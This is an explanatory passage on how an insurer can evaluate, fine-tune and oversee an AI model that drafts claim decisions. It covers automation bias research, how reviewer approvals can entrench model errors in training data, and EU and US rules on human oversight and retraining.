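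The team collected labels from more than 5,000 cases and used them to retrain the system's document search, its ranking of the results and the model that writes replies. They retrained the reply model, which came from Mistral, with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. They compared the retrained system with the original and with one trained on labels that people had made separately from live work.

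| Score (0 to 1) | Original | Trained on separate labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

People preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33% of the time. An update took weeks instead of three months. Separate labels alone produced more than half of the gain in helpfulness, so the advantage of using live work is smaller than it first appears. The test cases also came from the live labels, which favours the last column. Airbnb assessed its own system, and over a fairly short period.

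In another comparison, training on replies chosen by clear worker preference alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness reached 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Whether a worker is willing to send a reply to a customer seems to be a useful check on their preference between two drafts.

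Going by the median time for each step, labelling took about six minutes a case, or about an hour a day for a worker who labelled 11 cases. Zhao and colleagues report that productivity held up, but warn that workers could tire of the task over longer periods. Some of the labelling went unused because an automatic filter discarded about a third of the examples before the team trained the reply-writing model. Workers' notes on missing information held up better under review when they made them immediately (76.5% agreement) than after the conversation ended (63.9%), but they could leave the other labels until later.

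Fine-tuning on old records takes less staff time, but it teaches the model to repeat past decisions. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on a company's past warranty claims to propose repairs. In a test of 200 claims, human judges found that 81.5% of its proposals closely matched the repair on record, compared with 56% to 64% of usable answers from small models without this training. However, if the company had often approved the wrong repair, the model would have scored well for proposing it again.

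An organisation can learn much less from clicks. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, report that an assistant serving more than 30,000 employees at NVIDIA received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. The team traced 26 of them to questions that had gone to the wrong part of the system. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. About another 3% of the ratings came from faulty rewording of the question. The team fine-tuned small models to fix both faults, but the two faults together explained less than a tenth of the complaints. Employees often gave no reason for a rating, or gave one that didn't identify the real cause.

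### A private test, a fixed version and a log

Whether or not it fine-tunes the model, the insurer needs its own evidence about the drafts. It can get this from a private test set, a collection of claims with settled answers that neither the developer nor the fine-tuning team sees. The set should include pairs like those in *InsClaimBench*, such as the tenant's claim with and without the plumber's note. The people who settle the answers should not see the model's drafts, which might sway them. With 400 claims, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points, so the test would reveal a large decline but could easily miss a small one.

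A test result applies to only one version of a model. Developers often sell dated versions alongside a name that always points to the newest one, and an insurer that uses the newest may find that its letters have changed unexpectedly. Staying on a dated version prevents this, but it also preserves that version's faults, and developers eventually retire old models. The insurer can run its test set on each new version before switching, and keep the old one available for a few weeks in case problems that the test missed appear in live claims.

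A log of overrides should record the draft, the final decision, the reason for any change, the model version and the adjuster's name. If the tenant complains, the insurer can work out who decided what. It may also notice that adjusters made the same correction 30 times in a month, which is a good reason to change the instructions.

The override rate by itself is hard to interpret. If adjusters change 6% of drafts, the model might be right 94% of the time, or it might be wrong 20% of the time, with adjusters missing at least 70% of its errors. To find out which, the insurer has to have some claims decided by people who haven't seen a draft.

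### When the adjuster follows the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it persists with new AI tools, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. This is a problem for insurers and also for public policy, because at least 41 policies call for people to oversee government algorithms on the assumption that they can do so effectively. If they can't, the requirement may do harm, because a reviewer's signature makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives its managers someone else to blame.

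In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules, even though those rules appeared on every screen.

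Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also accepted more of the correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

The draft refusing the tenant's claim contains the kind of error that people caught least often. Nothing in it looks odd, and it is wrong only because of an exception elsewhere in the policy. An adjuster can also approve the draft with a click, but has to write a new letter to reject it.

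Adjusters may do better than these participants, who were crowdworkers with no stake in the figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts do realistic tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fits this pattern. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct their own mistake. When the advice was wrong, the experts gave in to it more than 7% of the time, because the 560 assessments include those where it was right.

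A trial with doctors is less reassuring. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either unaltered advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore the advice. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some erroneous advice scored 73.3%. If the second group also scored 84.9% on its three unaltered cases, it averaged only about 62% on the three with errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

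Better interfaces can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received chatbot advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating that three other models gave its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, although the uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points. A claims system could show similar ratings, but they would miss any error that all the models share.

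### How approvals confirm the model's errors

Automation bias also degrades the data that the insurer might train on. When an adjuster sends a wrong draft unchanged, the log entry looks the same as the approval of a correct draft.

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 decisions and wrongly refuses 200 claims because it overlooks the exception for hidden leaks. Suppose also that adjusters catch 31% of these errors, the rate that Beck and colleagues found for broken rules, and change none of the correct drafts.

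| What happens | Claims | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is right and the adjuster approves it | 800 | Approval |
| The draft is wrong and the adjuster corrects it | 62 | Override |
| The draft is wrong and the adjuster approves it | 138 | Approval |

The log contains 938 approvals, so the model appears to be right 94% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. In the 200 claims where the exception matters, 69% of the records support the model's mistake. If the insurer treats each record as a choice between refusing and paying, preference training will amplify that majority. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to refuse or pay, the earlier formula gives a refusal rate above 99.9% for these claims. A test set built from approved decisions would contain the same errors, so the retrained model would score well on it.

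Beck and colleagues argue that missed errors can pass into the next generation of models in this way, though they didn't train a model to test this. They also cite evidence that people who review suggested labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch. Systematic errors do more harm in training than random ones, as is also the case with labels written by chatbots.

The insurer can break the loop by having adjusters decide a random sample of claims before they see any draft. If it handles 10,000 claims a year, a 5% sample gives 500 independent decisions. It can use some to test the model and others to train it. All of them help show how much the drafts influence adjusters. Successful appeals are another source of corrections, but they cover only claimants who knew enough to appeal.

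### What the law requires

Ratings that a developer collected during training fulfil none of the duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for overseeing high-risk systems. The Act divides these duties between the system's provider and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

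Article 15 deals with loops like the one in the insurer's log. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

The tenant's claim probably falls outside these articles. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims. The insurer would come under the rules if it used the model to price health cover. Data protection law applies more widely. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. If an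 adjuster approves every refusal without reading it, the approvals do little to show that a human made the decision.

Fine-tuning can also shift duties from one company to another. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on much heavier duties. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in that assessment don't count. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as pricing health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever those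 providers are based.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have a grace period that ends if their design changes significantly, so extensive retraining could bring an older system under the rules.

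US rules for medical devices address retraining more directly. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for changes to a device's AI software. The manufacturer writes a plan describing the intended changes, their risks, and how it will test and introduce them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Some other changes still require an application.

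An approved plan controls how the software may change, but a doctor still has to decide whether the software's reading of a particular scan is right. The insurer could write a similar plan before it fine-tunes its model, setting out which changes it will allow, what score the new version must reach on the private test, and who can refuse to release it.

### The case for using both, and the cost

Training and run-time review each catch errors that the other misses. Suppose again that the model gets 200 of 1,000 drafts wrong. If adjusters catch half of these errors, 100 wrong decisions reach claimants. Better training that halves the model's errors would also leave 100 without review. Using both reduces the number to 50. Adjusters may catch a smaller share once errors become rarer and less obvious, but even if they catch only 30%, 70 wrong decisions reach claimants.

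Review can also make results worse. If a much better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, adjusters who catch half of them but wrongly change 2% of the good drafts would leave about 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. The insurer can discover this only if it checks samples of both overrides and approvals.

Full review also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,000 claims a year takes almost 1,700 hours, not counting the time to label data, maintain a test set or retrain a model. The insurer will have to repeat some of that work whenever the developer retires the underlying model version. It will also have to protect the medical and financial details in its logs.

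It therefore makes sense to concentrate review where mistakes do the most harm. For this insurer, that probably means reading every refusal and every unusually low offer, but only a random sample of full payments. A wrongly refused claimant may accept the refusal without challenging it, whereas an overpaid claimant can wait for the insurer to notice the mistake.

Another weakness of an insurer's own feedback is that the insurer has an interest in the result. If managers reward adjusters for keeping payments low, the adjusters' corrections will lean towards refusal, and so will a model trained on them. The developer's raters at least have no stake in the claim for the tenant's laptop. Blind decisions don't solve this problem if the same adjusters make them under the same incentives, so someone outside the claims department should decide the correct answers for the test set.

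The adjuster also needs enough time to disagree with the model. A target of 60 claims in an eight-hour shift leaves eight minutes for each, and finding the exception, reading the plumber's note and rewriting the letter could easily take twenty. An adjuster who does this for the tenant will fall behind on other claims unless the insurer has allowed for it in the target.
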